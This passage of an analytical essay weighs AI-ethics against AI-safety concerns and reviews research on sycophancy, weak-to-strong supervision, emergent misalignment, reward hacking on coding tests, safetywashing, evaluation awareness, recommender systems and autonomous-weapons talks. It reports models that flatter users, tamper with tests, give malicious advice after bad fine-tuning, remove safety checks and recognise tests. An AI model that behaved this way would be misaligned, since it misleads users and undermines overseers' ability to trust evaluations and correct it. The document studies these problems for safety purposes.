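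Next, Grunewald used Google searches from January 2022 onwards to estimate whether interest in existential risk reduced interest in other subjects. He assumed that general interest in AI affects both, and adjusted for it. He also assumed that the other influences on searches for one subject are independent of those on searches for the others. The table gives some of his estimates in standard deviations, which measure how much each series normally varies. The middle columns give the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in interest in existential risk. The last column compares searches after the warnings of spring 2023 with searches between ChatGPT's launch and those warnings.

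| Search | Estimated effect | 95% interval | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to +0.30 | −0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

Grunewald named only copyright as a possible exception to his finding of no distraction. His estimate for "AI ethics" is also negative, and its interval also excludes zero, though the effect is small. Searches for both subjects still rose considerably, so the warnings could at most have slowed the rise.

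He admitted that his assumptions were not accurate. If a famous author sues an AI company in a week when nobody is talking about extinction, searches for copyright will rise while searches for existential risk are low, and this will appear in the model as distraction. The positive estimates have a similar problem. Journalists who covered the warnings often wanted a critic to quote, which would lead readers to search for Emily Bender. They might learn her opinion of the pause letter without learning anything about the workers she wants to protect. The same problem applies to Grunewald's finding that AI ethics advocates gained Twitter followers faster during and after the warnings.

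Grants are better evidence, since they pay for work. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, a rise from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. Ford also raised its support for Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. But Grunewald's list includes no renewal of the two-year, $1 million grant that the MacArthur Foundation gave Gebru's institute in 2021. In November 2023 ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying how soon they would spend it.

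These figures make it hard to believe that the warnings caused an immediate collapse in funding for AI ethics. But they cover only a few well-known groups, and because foundations often take months to decide on a grant, some of the decisions may have been under way before the warnings. The figures also end before Coefficient Giving more than tripled its grants for technical AI safety in 2025, and they can't rule out that smaller groups without a famous founder have struggled since then.

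### Newspapers and parliaments since then

If warnings of extinction had dominated the news, they should make up a large share of stories about the dangers of AI. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles that described negative effects of AI, published by news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. One article could fall into several categories.

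| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13% of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. Europe and the Middle East had the highest share of articles on existential risk, at only 9%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also found that journalists put more weight on tangible social harms than researchers do.

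Allaham and colleagues sorted the articles with a language model, which often assigned different categories than the human coders did. They could not retrieve most of the articles they identified, partly because of paywalls, so the sample may underrepresent newspapers that charge readers. They also counted articles without measuring their prominence, and a front-page story about extinction may influence a minister more than twenty short reports on privacy. Still, these proportions would be unlikely if extinction had crowded out everything else.

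The shares don't measure whether the warnings changed how much newspapers covered present harms. Coverage of discrimination might have reached 16% without the warnings. Newspapers could also have made room for articles about extinction by printing less about subjects unrelated to AI, such as sport, in which case AI's present harms would have lost no coverage.

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) covers what members of 33 parliaments have said about AI and work. Job losses and insecure incomes made up 53.1% of what they said about threats, and control of workers by AI made up another 19.5%. The leading topic in what they said about regulation was protection for copyright, creative work and the media, at 36.1%. Grunewald had found the clearest sign of distraction on copyright, but any loss of interest doesn't seem to have stopped legislators from discussing it. The sample covers only debates about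 work, so it can't show how much time the same parliaments spent on extinction.

### Which warnings move people

Some people who fear extinction now think that warning about it is bad strategy. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States in October 2025. They work for campaign and policy groups and want the public to demand rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

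The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and the participant chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Each participant therefore saw each message about three times, alongside different messages. Unlike the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, this method doesn't let people call everything important.

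Jobs ranked first among the message themes and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk ranked last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. The messages about children were the most consistent, while one badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Each theme had only three messages, so a few words can change a theme's score, and better writing might also raise the score for existential risk.

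Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect an AI takeover with anything in their own lives. They borrowed these explanations from research on other subjects and admit they have no direct evidence for them in the case of AI. They also point to Google searches, which showed little interest in AI regulation until August 2025, when news spread of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

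The test measured what people said would move them and did not track what they did. In focus groups, people worried about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility. No one tested whether a message about extinction makes a later message about jobs less effective, which would show more directly whether one distracts from the other.

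The result is only partly encouraging for AI ethics. It suggests that extinction competes weakly for public support, which makes it harder to blame the warnings when the public ignores present harms. But people responded to threats to their own work and to children, and much less to inequality. The six themes did not include racial discrimination, surveillance or the treatment of workers who label data. A campaign built on whatever moves the most people could leave these harms as neglected as before, even if nobody mentioned extinction. Critics who still believe that the warnings distract from present harms would do better to look for evidence in particular decisions, such as a foundation moving a grant or a committee cancelling a hearing.

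People in AI safety have less reason to fear that talking about extinction will draw attention from present harms, but more reason to doubt that it will win public support. Trippenbach and colleagues want them to start with harms that people already care about. Anger over chatbots and suicide, for instance, could lead to laws that require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks.

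They concede that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public but do nothing about the larger danger of extinction. Campaigners who had joined only because of that danger would then have to decide whether to keep working on children's safety. If they left, parents who had trusted them could complain of being abandoned, which is a stronger complaint than that warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms.

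## Laboratory tests of whether lessons from today's models carry over

People who fear extinction have more reason to keep working on today's chatbots if what they learn also applies to stronger models. Researchers can test this by finding a fault in a weak model or on an easy task, developing a fix, applying it to a stronger model or a harder task, and measuring how much of the benefit remains. They also have to check how the stronger model behaves without the fix, because it might have improved anyway.

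Sometimes an explanation carries over. If researchers know why a weak model flatters people, they can predict that a stronger one trained in the same way will flatter people too. That prediction can be correct even if nobody has solved the flattery problem.

### Learning from human feedback

Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, two of the six researchers behind the cleaning robot example, published "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" with four colleagues in 2017. People often can't write down a rule for what they want from an AI, but they can say which of two attempts is better. The researchers used such comparisons to train AI systems to play video games and control simulated robots.

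Developers later applied the idea to language models. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe the usual steps:

1. People compare several answers that a model gives to the same request and say which they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences.
3. They train the first model by reinforcement learning to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

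*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) writes the reward model's prediction as a formula:

estimated chance that people prefer answer *y* to answer *y′* = *F*(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y′*))

Here *x* is the conversation so far, *r* is the score, and *F* turns a difference between two scores into a probability. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, agreeable answers get higher scores, and the last step makes the model produce more of them.

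The method made chatbots much more usable. Before such training, even GPT-4 didn't readily follow instructions. Researchers first tried the method on games, and it became a core part of how developers train products like ChatGPT, so it is probably the best example of practice that carried over. It also gives some support to Nielsen's complaint that alignment work speeds up AI, since a chatbot that does what people ask is a much better product.

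Sycophancy, the method's main weakness, carried over too. It is the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the user has hinted at it. Ajeya Cotra, who proposed the sandwiching experiments, warned about sycophancy in 2021, and a year later other researchers demonstrated it in models trained on human feedback. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reported it in five AI assistants that the public was already using, and found that models of human preferences sometimes scored a flattering answer above a more truthful one. At that point researchers still had no reliable way to fix the problem.

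### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users soon complained that the updated model praised almost any idea. Some reported that it supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version.

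OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the mistake. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that looked helpful individually. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The pre-release tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems.

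Cotra's warning was four years old by then. The knowledge had carried over from research to products, but the company hadn't turned it into a check that could stop a release. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a model's launch even when its metrics look good. Grosof hoped that making safety methods standard early would bring this benefit.

Chugg could fairly cite this case too. Nobody foresaw how the changes would combine, and the company discovered the fault by releasing the update, then corrected it within days. But it could do so because flattery is easy to recognise once enough people compare their experiences. Ratings from those same users had made the problem worse, and if users had liked the fault without ever noticing it, their ratings would have continued to reinforce it.

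### Weak supervisors and strong students

Human feedback works well when people can tell a good answer from a bad one, but nobody could reliably judge a million lines of complicated code written by a superhuman AI. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied that problem before such an AI existed by putting a weak model in place of the human supervisor.

They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with all its mistakes. Next they trained a much larger model on those labels. Finally they trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to see how good it could be. That gives three scores, for the supervisor, the student and the ceiling:

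share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor would also score 60% and recover none of it.

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 sets of language questions, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer. The largest model took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest.

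| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the conversations themselves |

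The students nearly always beat their supervisors. When the smallest supervisor trained the largest student on the language questions, rewarding confidence raised the share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. But this is an uncomfortable way to align a model, since it encourages the model to overrule its supervisor. That helps if the model can already produce the right answer and training only has to bring it out, but it would not correct a model that was confidently pursuing the wrong goal.

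Results were worst on predicting preferences, the task closest to how developers align chatbots. The remedies also did not carry over from one task to another. Intermediate models helped a lot in chess, slightly on the language questions and not at all on preferences.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their results may be too optimistic. First, their large models had not been trained to imitate small models, whereas a superhuman AI will probably be very good at imitating people and might learn to reproduce its human supervisors' answers, including their mistakes. Second, the large models' original training included human answers to many similar questions, but nobody can supply a superhuman AI with examples of superhuman answers.

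Later work has mostly confirmed that the supervisor limits how well the student performs. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's errors and traces them mainly to the weak model and to what the training rewards. *Trust Functions* (2026) adds that a supervisor's confident mistakes do the most damage when the student is given data unlike its training data, which happens whenever people use a model for something new.

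The most impressive result since then came from AI systems doing the research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a test of chat preferences. Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. This figure is probably too high because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Their ideas' performance elsewhere is more informative.

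Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and code. The best one worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's unaided guesses, which were much worse for code. They also took an idea that had recovered 78% of the gap in a small experiment and tried it on a full-sized model, Claude Sonnet 4, in Anthropic's own training system. On this first attempt, it improved the score by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they adapted it badly.

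### Bad training that spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on answers that contained insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment. It bears on the practice argument because it is an unwanted kind of transfer, from one small task to a model's behaviour in general.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with right and wrong answers. Then they trained copies of GPT-4o on the wrong answers and asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. A copy trained only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Copies trained on right answers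 stayed well behaved. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misbehavior than absurd ones.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into about two million features. Among those that became more active after the bad training, they found one that normally responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and weakening it in the damaged copies reduced their misbehaviour. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from the text it reads, and that training on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate characters who would give such advice, including their other behaviour.

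This understanding has held up fairly well on other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and could use them to produce or suppress misbehaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama's rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the better a model learns its narrow bad lesson, the further the damage usually spreads. They could also use a model's internal activity before the bad training to partly predict which questions it would later answer badly.

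It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary training, because most of these experiments used wrong answers that an AI had written for the purpose. Vetter and colleagues found that human-written documents about villains did not reliably cause the problem, although questions and answers made from the same documents did. Zhang and colleagues found that human answers to chemistry questions online could also cause it. Answers that readers had voted down did more harm, but even the most popular ones did some. This suggests that part of the damage comes from a model losing its earlier safety training, regardless of what the new data teaches.

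### Cheating on code

Reward hacking, as in the example of the cleaning robot that switches off its own vision, is now a practical problem. Developers train models to program by rewarding them when their code passes automatic tests, and a model can sometimes get the reward by tampering with the tests.

Wang and colleagues examined whether this habit spreads too. One version of OpenAI's o3-mini had learned to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks because its grader didn't detect the cheating. They compared it with a version that had a stricter grader and almost never cheated. They also trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating.

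None of the cheating models gave a misaligned answer to any of the 44 questions, so a developer who relied on that test would have cleared them all. But on other tests, both models were more likely to answer confidently when a question needed tools they didn't have, and more willing to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal. GPT-4o also made up more facts about events it couldn't have known about. The toxic persona feature was more active in GPT-4o as well, so looking inside the model gave a hint that the 44 questions didn't. In another experiment, the same feature's activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model still behaved perfectly.

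These results support an early fear in AI safety, that an AI which learns to exploit its reward on one task may do the same on others. They also support practice on current models, because reasoning about an imaginary robot could not have shown which test would catch the problem.

### Remedies that hold, and remedies that hide the fault

Emergent misalignment was surprisingly easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the copy of GPT-4o that had learned insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, but it didn't fully remove the original problem, because the resulting model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

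Adjusting a model's internal activity towards honesty had less effect on the damaged Llama model, where it cut the rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 21% and 24%.

Another remedy is to tell the model to misbehave during training. Malicious examples then fit the instructions, so training puts less pressure on the model to become malicious in general. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on insecure code under the instruction to be a "malicious, evil assistant" behaved normally once the instruction was removed. But the malice came back when the model was told it was evil and, to some degree, when an instruction merely mentioned writing code, even secure code. A second 2025 paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the idea on harmless traits. The model stayed playful without picking up a habit of brevity, though with other traits the instruction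 sometimes overshot.

A developer who tested such a model only under normal conditions would conclude that the remedy had worked. How well it works in practice depends on whether users ever create conditions like those in training, which is hard to predict.

### Ten faults, tried on larger models

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the most direct test of transfer so far. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to correct one fault at a time in small open models. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy, reward hacking, privacy violations and social bias. For each fault, the agents could see their scores on three to five tests, while the researchers kept one more test hidden.

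On the tests the agents could see, the best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. All ten methods also improved results on the hidden test. The improvements held when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When agents worked with only one test, the methods they found did not generalise. This fits the earlier illustration with invented numbers, in which the choice of near problem mattered more than repetition.

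The same procedure worked on social bias and privacy, which are central concerns of AI ethics, and on deception and power seeking, which are central concerns of AI safety. This is some evidence that the two fields can share engineering methods. It is weaker evidence that people can learn how to fix one fault by fixing another, since the agents developed a separate method for each.

Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect score on an automated audit of the ten faults. Anthropic's full alignment training, used for the finished Opus 4.8, closed 72%.

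This is a striking result for so little data, but it is less impressive given that Sonnet 5 was choosing examples to improve the score on the same audit that produced the 65%. Sonnet 5 was also barely weaker than its student, scoring 156 against 158 on an index of general capability. Chen and colleagues add that they don't know whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks. The 72% also means that a leading model of 2026 kept more than a quarter of its measured faults after all its developer's alignment work.

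### Scores that rise on their own

A newer model may do better on a safety test simply because it is more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety, checked how common this is. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, and calculated how closely the ranking by capability matched the ranking on various safety tests, all scored so that higher means safer.

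| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 33% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 29% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power seeking in text games | −50% |
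| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance exams have a correlation of about 82%. So ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench measured little that ordinary tests of ability didn't. A company could train a larger model and present the resulting rise in its TruthfulQA score as progress in safety.

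Safety spending can't explain most of the correlation. The companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training, but Ren and colleagues found only somewhat weaker correlations in models that had not yet been through chat training, 70% for TruthfulQA and 64% for MT-Bench.

A fault that disappears as models improve gives safety researchers little to practise on. By this measure, they should practise on faults that greater capability doesn't fix, such as sycophancy, which was worse in more capable models, and bias, which was mostly unrelated to capability. Someone who cares only about extinction therefore has a reason to take an interest in discrimination by AI. That reason isn't conclusive, because a low correlation with capability shows only that a test measures something else, and what researchers learn from bias may still not apply to deception. The 26 models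 tested also date from 2024 or earlier.

### Tests that models recognise

All these experiments assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. That assumption has become harder to defend, because leading models can often tell when someone is evaluating them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) starts from that finding and introduces a way to measure how easily models recognise particular tests, including those in current system cards, the reports developers publish about a new model's abilities and safety.

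*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) states that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all reported evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, in their own models. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that an outside evaluator had declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned. The model had said so often that it was being tested that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

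*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes two ways the UK's AI Security Institute measures whether models recognize that they are being tested. Researchers count how often a model mentions unprompted that it may be in a test, and they ask it directly to tell tests from records of real use. Some awareness may be unavoidable. Many of the dangers evaluators care about arise only in situations where nobody yet uses AI, so a well-informed model has good reason to suspect a test.

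A model can recognise a test and still behave as usual, so awareness alone doesn't prove the results wrong. But researchers can't learn how recognising a test changes behaviour by studying models too weak to tell a test from real use. The problem also limits every other lesson, because a remedy that seems to carry over to a stronger model may only have taught it how to behave in tests. Because of this danger, Chen and colleagues rejected any training that made the early Opus 4.8 more aware of evaluation.

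### Models far stronger than their overseers

Broad lessons have carried over best so far. Learning from human preferences moved from games to chatbots, the warnings about sycophancy and reward hacking came true in much larger systems, and the explanation of emergent misalignment fits models from several developers. Specific methods have a more mixed record. Chen and colleagues' methods held on models a few times larger, but the idea that Wen and colleagues transferred to a full-sized model produced almost no improvement. Researchers have therefore been better at predicting what will go wrong than at finding fixes that still work later.

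These experiments don't show what would happen with an AI far more capable than the people in charge of it. To calculate the share of the gap recovered, Burns and colleagues needed the correct answers, both to train the model that set the ceiling and to grade the student. In every such experiment, the weak supervisor only stands in for the overseer. The researchers know more than it does and can see when it fails, but nobody would be able to do that with a superhuman AI.

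One way round this is to go in small steps, with each model helping to align a slightly stronger one, as Sonnet 5 did with Opus 4.8. Small steps did help in chess, but small losses can add up. If each step preserved 95% of a model's good behaviour and nobody repaired the losses, about 60% would remain after ten steps. People could repair the losses as long as they could still detect them, which would get harder with each step.

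Failures in these experiments are easier to interpret than successes. If a method can't get a large model to predict human preferences from a small model's labels, even though researchers have the correct answers, developers have good reason not to rely on it for an AI that nobody can check. A success shows only that the method worked across the gap between the models tested. Masrani made much the same point about medical trials. For people who think there will be only one chance to get advanced AI right, the experiments leave the most important case untested but still help them discard bad methods in advance.

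## Case histories of present problems used as practice

Experiments on AI models can show whether a fix still works on a stronger model, but not whether companies and governments learn from their mistakes. Evidence of that learning has to come from real problems that people treated as practice. The test is whether the lessons changed a later decision about a harder problem.

Published case histories can easily be unrepresentative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 projects try to prepare people for a larger problem and 20 succeed. If people write about all 20 successes but only 8 of the 80 failures, a reader will conclude that practice works 71% of the time instead of 20%. Successes can also be underreported, because a disaster prevented early leaves little to write about. Case histories also lack a control group, so even when things go well, it is hard to tell whether practice was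 the reason.

A case is more trustworthy if someone called it practice before the outcome was known, as happened with recommender systems in 2019 and autonomous weapons in 2020. COVID-19 and the AI incidents of 2026 are famous because they were dramatic, which makes them less typical.

### Recommender systems

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products each user sees. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon (2019) proposed that effective altruists work on these systems, partly as practice for aligning AGI. Sites such as Facebook and YouTube showed people whatever would get clicks and keep them watching, which is only loosely related to what users care about. Vendrov and Nixon thought getting these systems to serve what people would want on reflection was a small version of the problem of getting a much more capable AI to do the same.

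Because billions of people use recommender systems every day, studying them was expected to give researchers faster feedback than toy environments could. Intelligence agencies and companies also constantly try to manipulate their rankings, which tests a system's robustness more severely than any laboratory could.

Vendrov and Nixon guessed that solving the problem for recommender systems would solve 1–10% of the whole AGI alignment problem. They combined this with an estimate from 80,000 Hours that doubling the effort on AI risk would reduce it by about 1%:

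1% × (1% to 10%) = 0.01% to 0.1% less risk from AI

80,000 Hours had put the scale of AI risk at 3 billion years of healthy life a year, so the practice would be worth between 300,000 and 3 million healthy years. Vendrov and Nixon estimated that people spend 100 million years of their lives on these sites every year. If better recommendations made that time 1% better, the direct benefit to users would be 1 million healthy years. They scored the practice benefit higher, but multiplying their figures gives about the same size for both. Vendrov had very little confidence in any of these numbers.

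Rohin Shah objected in the comments that the evidence of harm from recommender systems was weak, and in 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note agreeing with him. Shah also argued that anyone whose main aim is to align AGI should do whatever seems best for that, which he doubted was work on recommender systems. A commenter who worked on Netflix's recommender raised the more basic problem of how to measure whether it was aligned with users' interests. This is a serious problem for a proposal that depends on fast feedback, because clicks arrive within seconds but what people would want on reflection is much harder to observe.

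The companies were already learning by trial and error. Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *What are you optimizing for?*, described how systems that maximized clicks had rewarded misleading headlines. Companies first turned to other measures, such as time spent on a page, and later trained models on human-labelled examples of clickbait. Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell called this approach "fundamentally reactive" because companies dealt with one problem at a time, often after it was widespread. A fix could also create a problem that was harder to measure. For example, rewarding time spent instead of clicks might reduce clickbait but make a product more addictive.

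Even here, feedback about longer-term effects was slow. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven platforms. Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. When YouTube demoted videos it considered trashy, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed some of its quality checks for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. In both cases a two-week test would probably have favoured the wrong choice.

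Platforms adopted only some of what they learned. According to Cunningham and colleagues, most large platforms still ranked posts mainly by predicted engagement in 2024. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop also used surveys asking people about particular posts, but companies that attend such workshops are probably more interested in surveys than most. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found the use of these surveys "far from pervasive".

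The best test of an alternative came from outside the companies. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recruited 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension. For six months around the 2024 presidential election, the extension used one of five ranking methods to change what most of them saw, while a control group kept the usual ranking. One method promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from reliable sources.

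Across all five methods combined, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as it has grown every two and a half years in recent decades. On the broader index the researchers had chosen in advance, the effect was only 0.027 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences, and the researchers detected no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. The effect might be larger if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, including on phones, because politicians and journalists would then have a reason to write differently.

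Some companies have tried related ideas. In 2023 the video site Dailymotion introduced a feed that mixes in opinions different from the user's own. X publishes a fact-check under a post only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. According to Dataconomy's *X wants Community Notes to find good posts* (2025), the company began testing whether the same method could pick out good posts. Tang (2025) describes Meta's plan to copy X's fact-checking system. But Meta can add fact-checks beneath posts without changing which posts people see.

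There is less sign that the lesson reached AI alignment. The main lesson engineers learned from recommender systems was that a system trained on people's immediate reactions learns to provoke those reactions. Five years after Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell wrote about clickbait, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's training, and the resulting model flattered people. The problem with recommender systems did share a fault with the later one, as Vendrov and Nixon had predicted, but OpenAI made the mistake anyway.

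### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Most lists of near-term AI problems include them, and they have also worried people who fear extinction. Anthony Aguirre (2020), in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, called governing them a "dry-run, and precedent" for governing AGI. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter.

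His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Governing AGI will require rival powers to agree on limits while each fears that the other will get ahead.
2. The methods and institutions for this won't appear quickly or from nowhere.
3. Most existing bodies that deal with AI avoid military questions because that makes agreement easier, so they get no practice at the hardest part.
4. Autonomous weapons raise the same difficulties, including secrecy, arms races and loss of control, but they are unpopular and have few powerful defenders.
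5. They are therefore the easiest place for military powers to practise agreeing.

A critic in the comments argued that a ban would be the wrong kind of practice. The critic said that people don't want to ban AGI forever, so they should learn to build dangerous systems responsibly, and a ban would remove the chance. Aguirre answered that the skill to practise was agreeing on which decisions people may hand over to machines, and that engineers could still learn from defensive and non-lethal systems, which hardly anyone wanted to ban.

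The critic also asked whether the landmine treaty had taught anyone anything useful about AGI. Aguirre thought the Biological Weapons Convention was a better comparison and that people had learned from it. One lesson is discouraging, because the convention has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining.

The two also disagreed about whether a treaty would save lives. Aguirre calculated that if autonomous weapons made nuclear war between major powers 10% more likely, the expected deaths over the next few decades would be between 500,000 and 150 million. The critic replied that wars involving states killed about 87,000 people a year, so automation that cut this by a quarter would save some 650,000 lives over three decades. The critic accepted that a 10% increase in the risk of nuclear war would outweigh this, but thought 10% was too high an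 estimate. Others rejected the campaign more broadly. Bogosian, in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, argued that effective altruists should put no effort into a ban, and a commenter on the LessWrong copy of Aguirre's essay said nobody had shown that more legislation would do more good than harm. If these critics are right, using the campaign as practice would harm people alive now.

Six years later, the powers had still not agreed. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports on the November conference of the 128 states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. But the convention works by consensus, so opposition from military powers, including the United States and Russia, was enough to prevent this. The conference instead gave a group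 of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft a text, and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the agreement a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the agreement as watered down.

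This result counts against Aguirre's fifth step. The critic had predicted that agreement would get harder as the weapons became more useful in battle, and that is plausibly what happened. By 2024, according to *Position: AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, machine learning was already helping such weapons replace soldiers in many roles.

The talks showed a problem that also applies to governing AGI, which is that a body that works by consensus gives a veto to the countries most likely to win a race. Supporters of a treaty can leave such a body and negotiate their own agreement, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s. The United States, Russia and China never joined that agreement. It still protects many people because dozens of other countries gave up the weapon, but an AGI treaty without the United States and China would leave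 out the countries with the leading developers.

The practice may also finish too late. The experts will still be drafting in 2028, a year after the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher.

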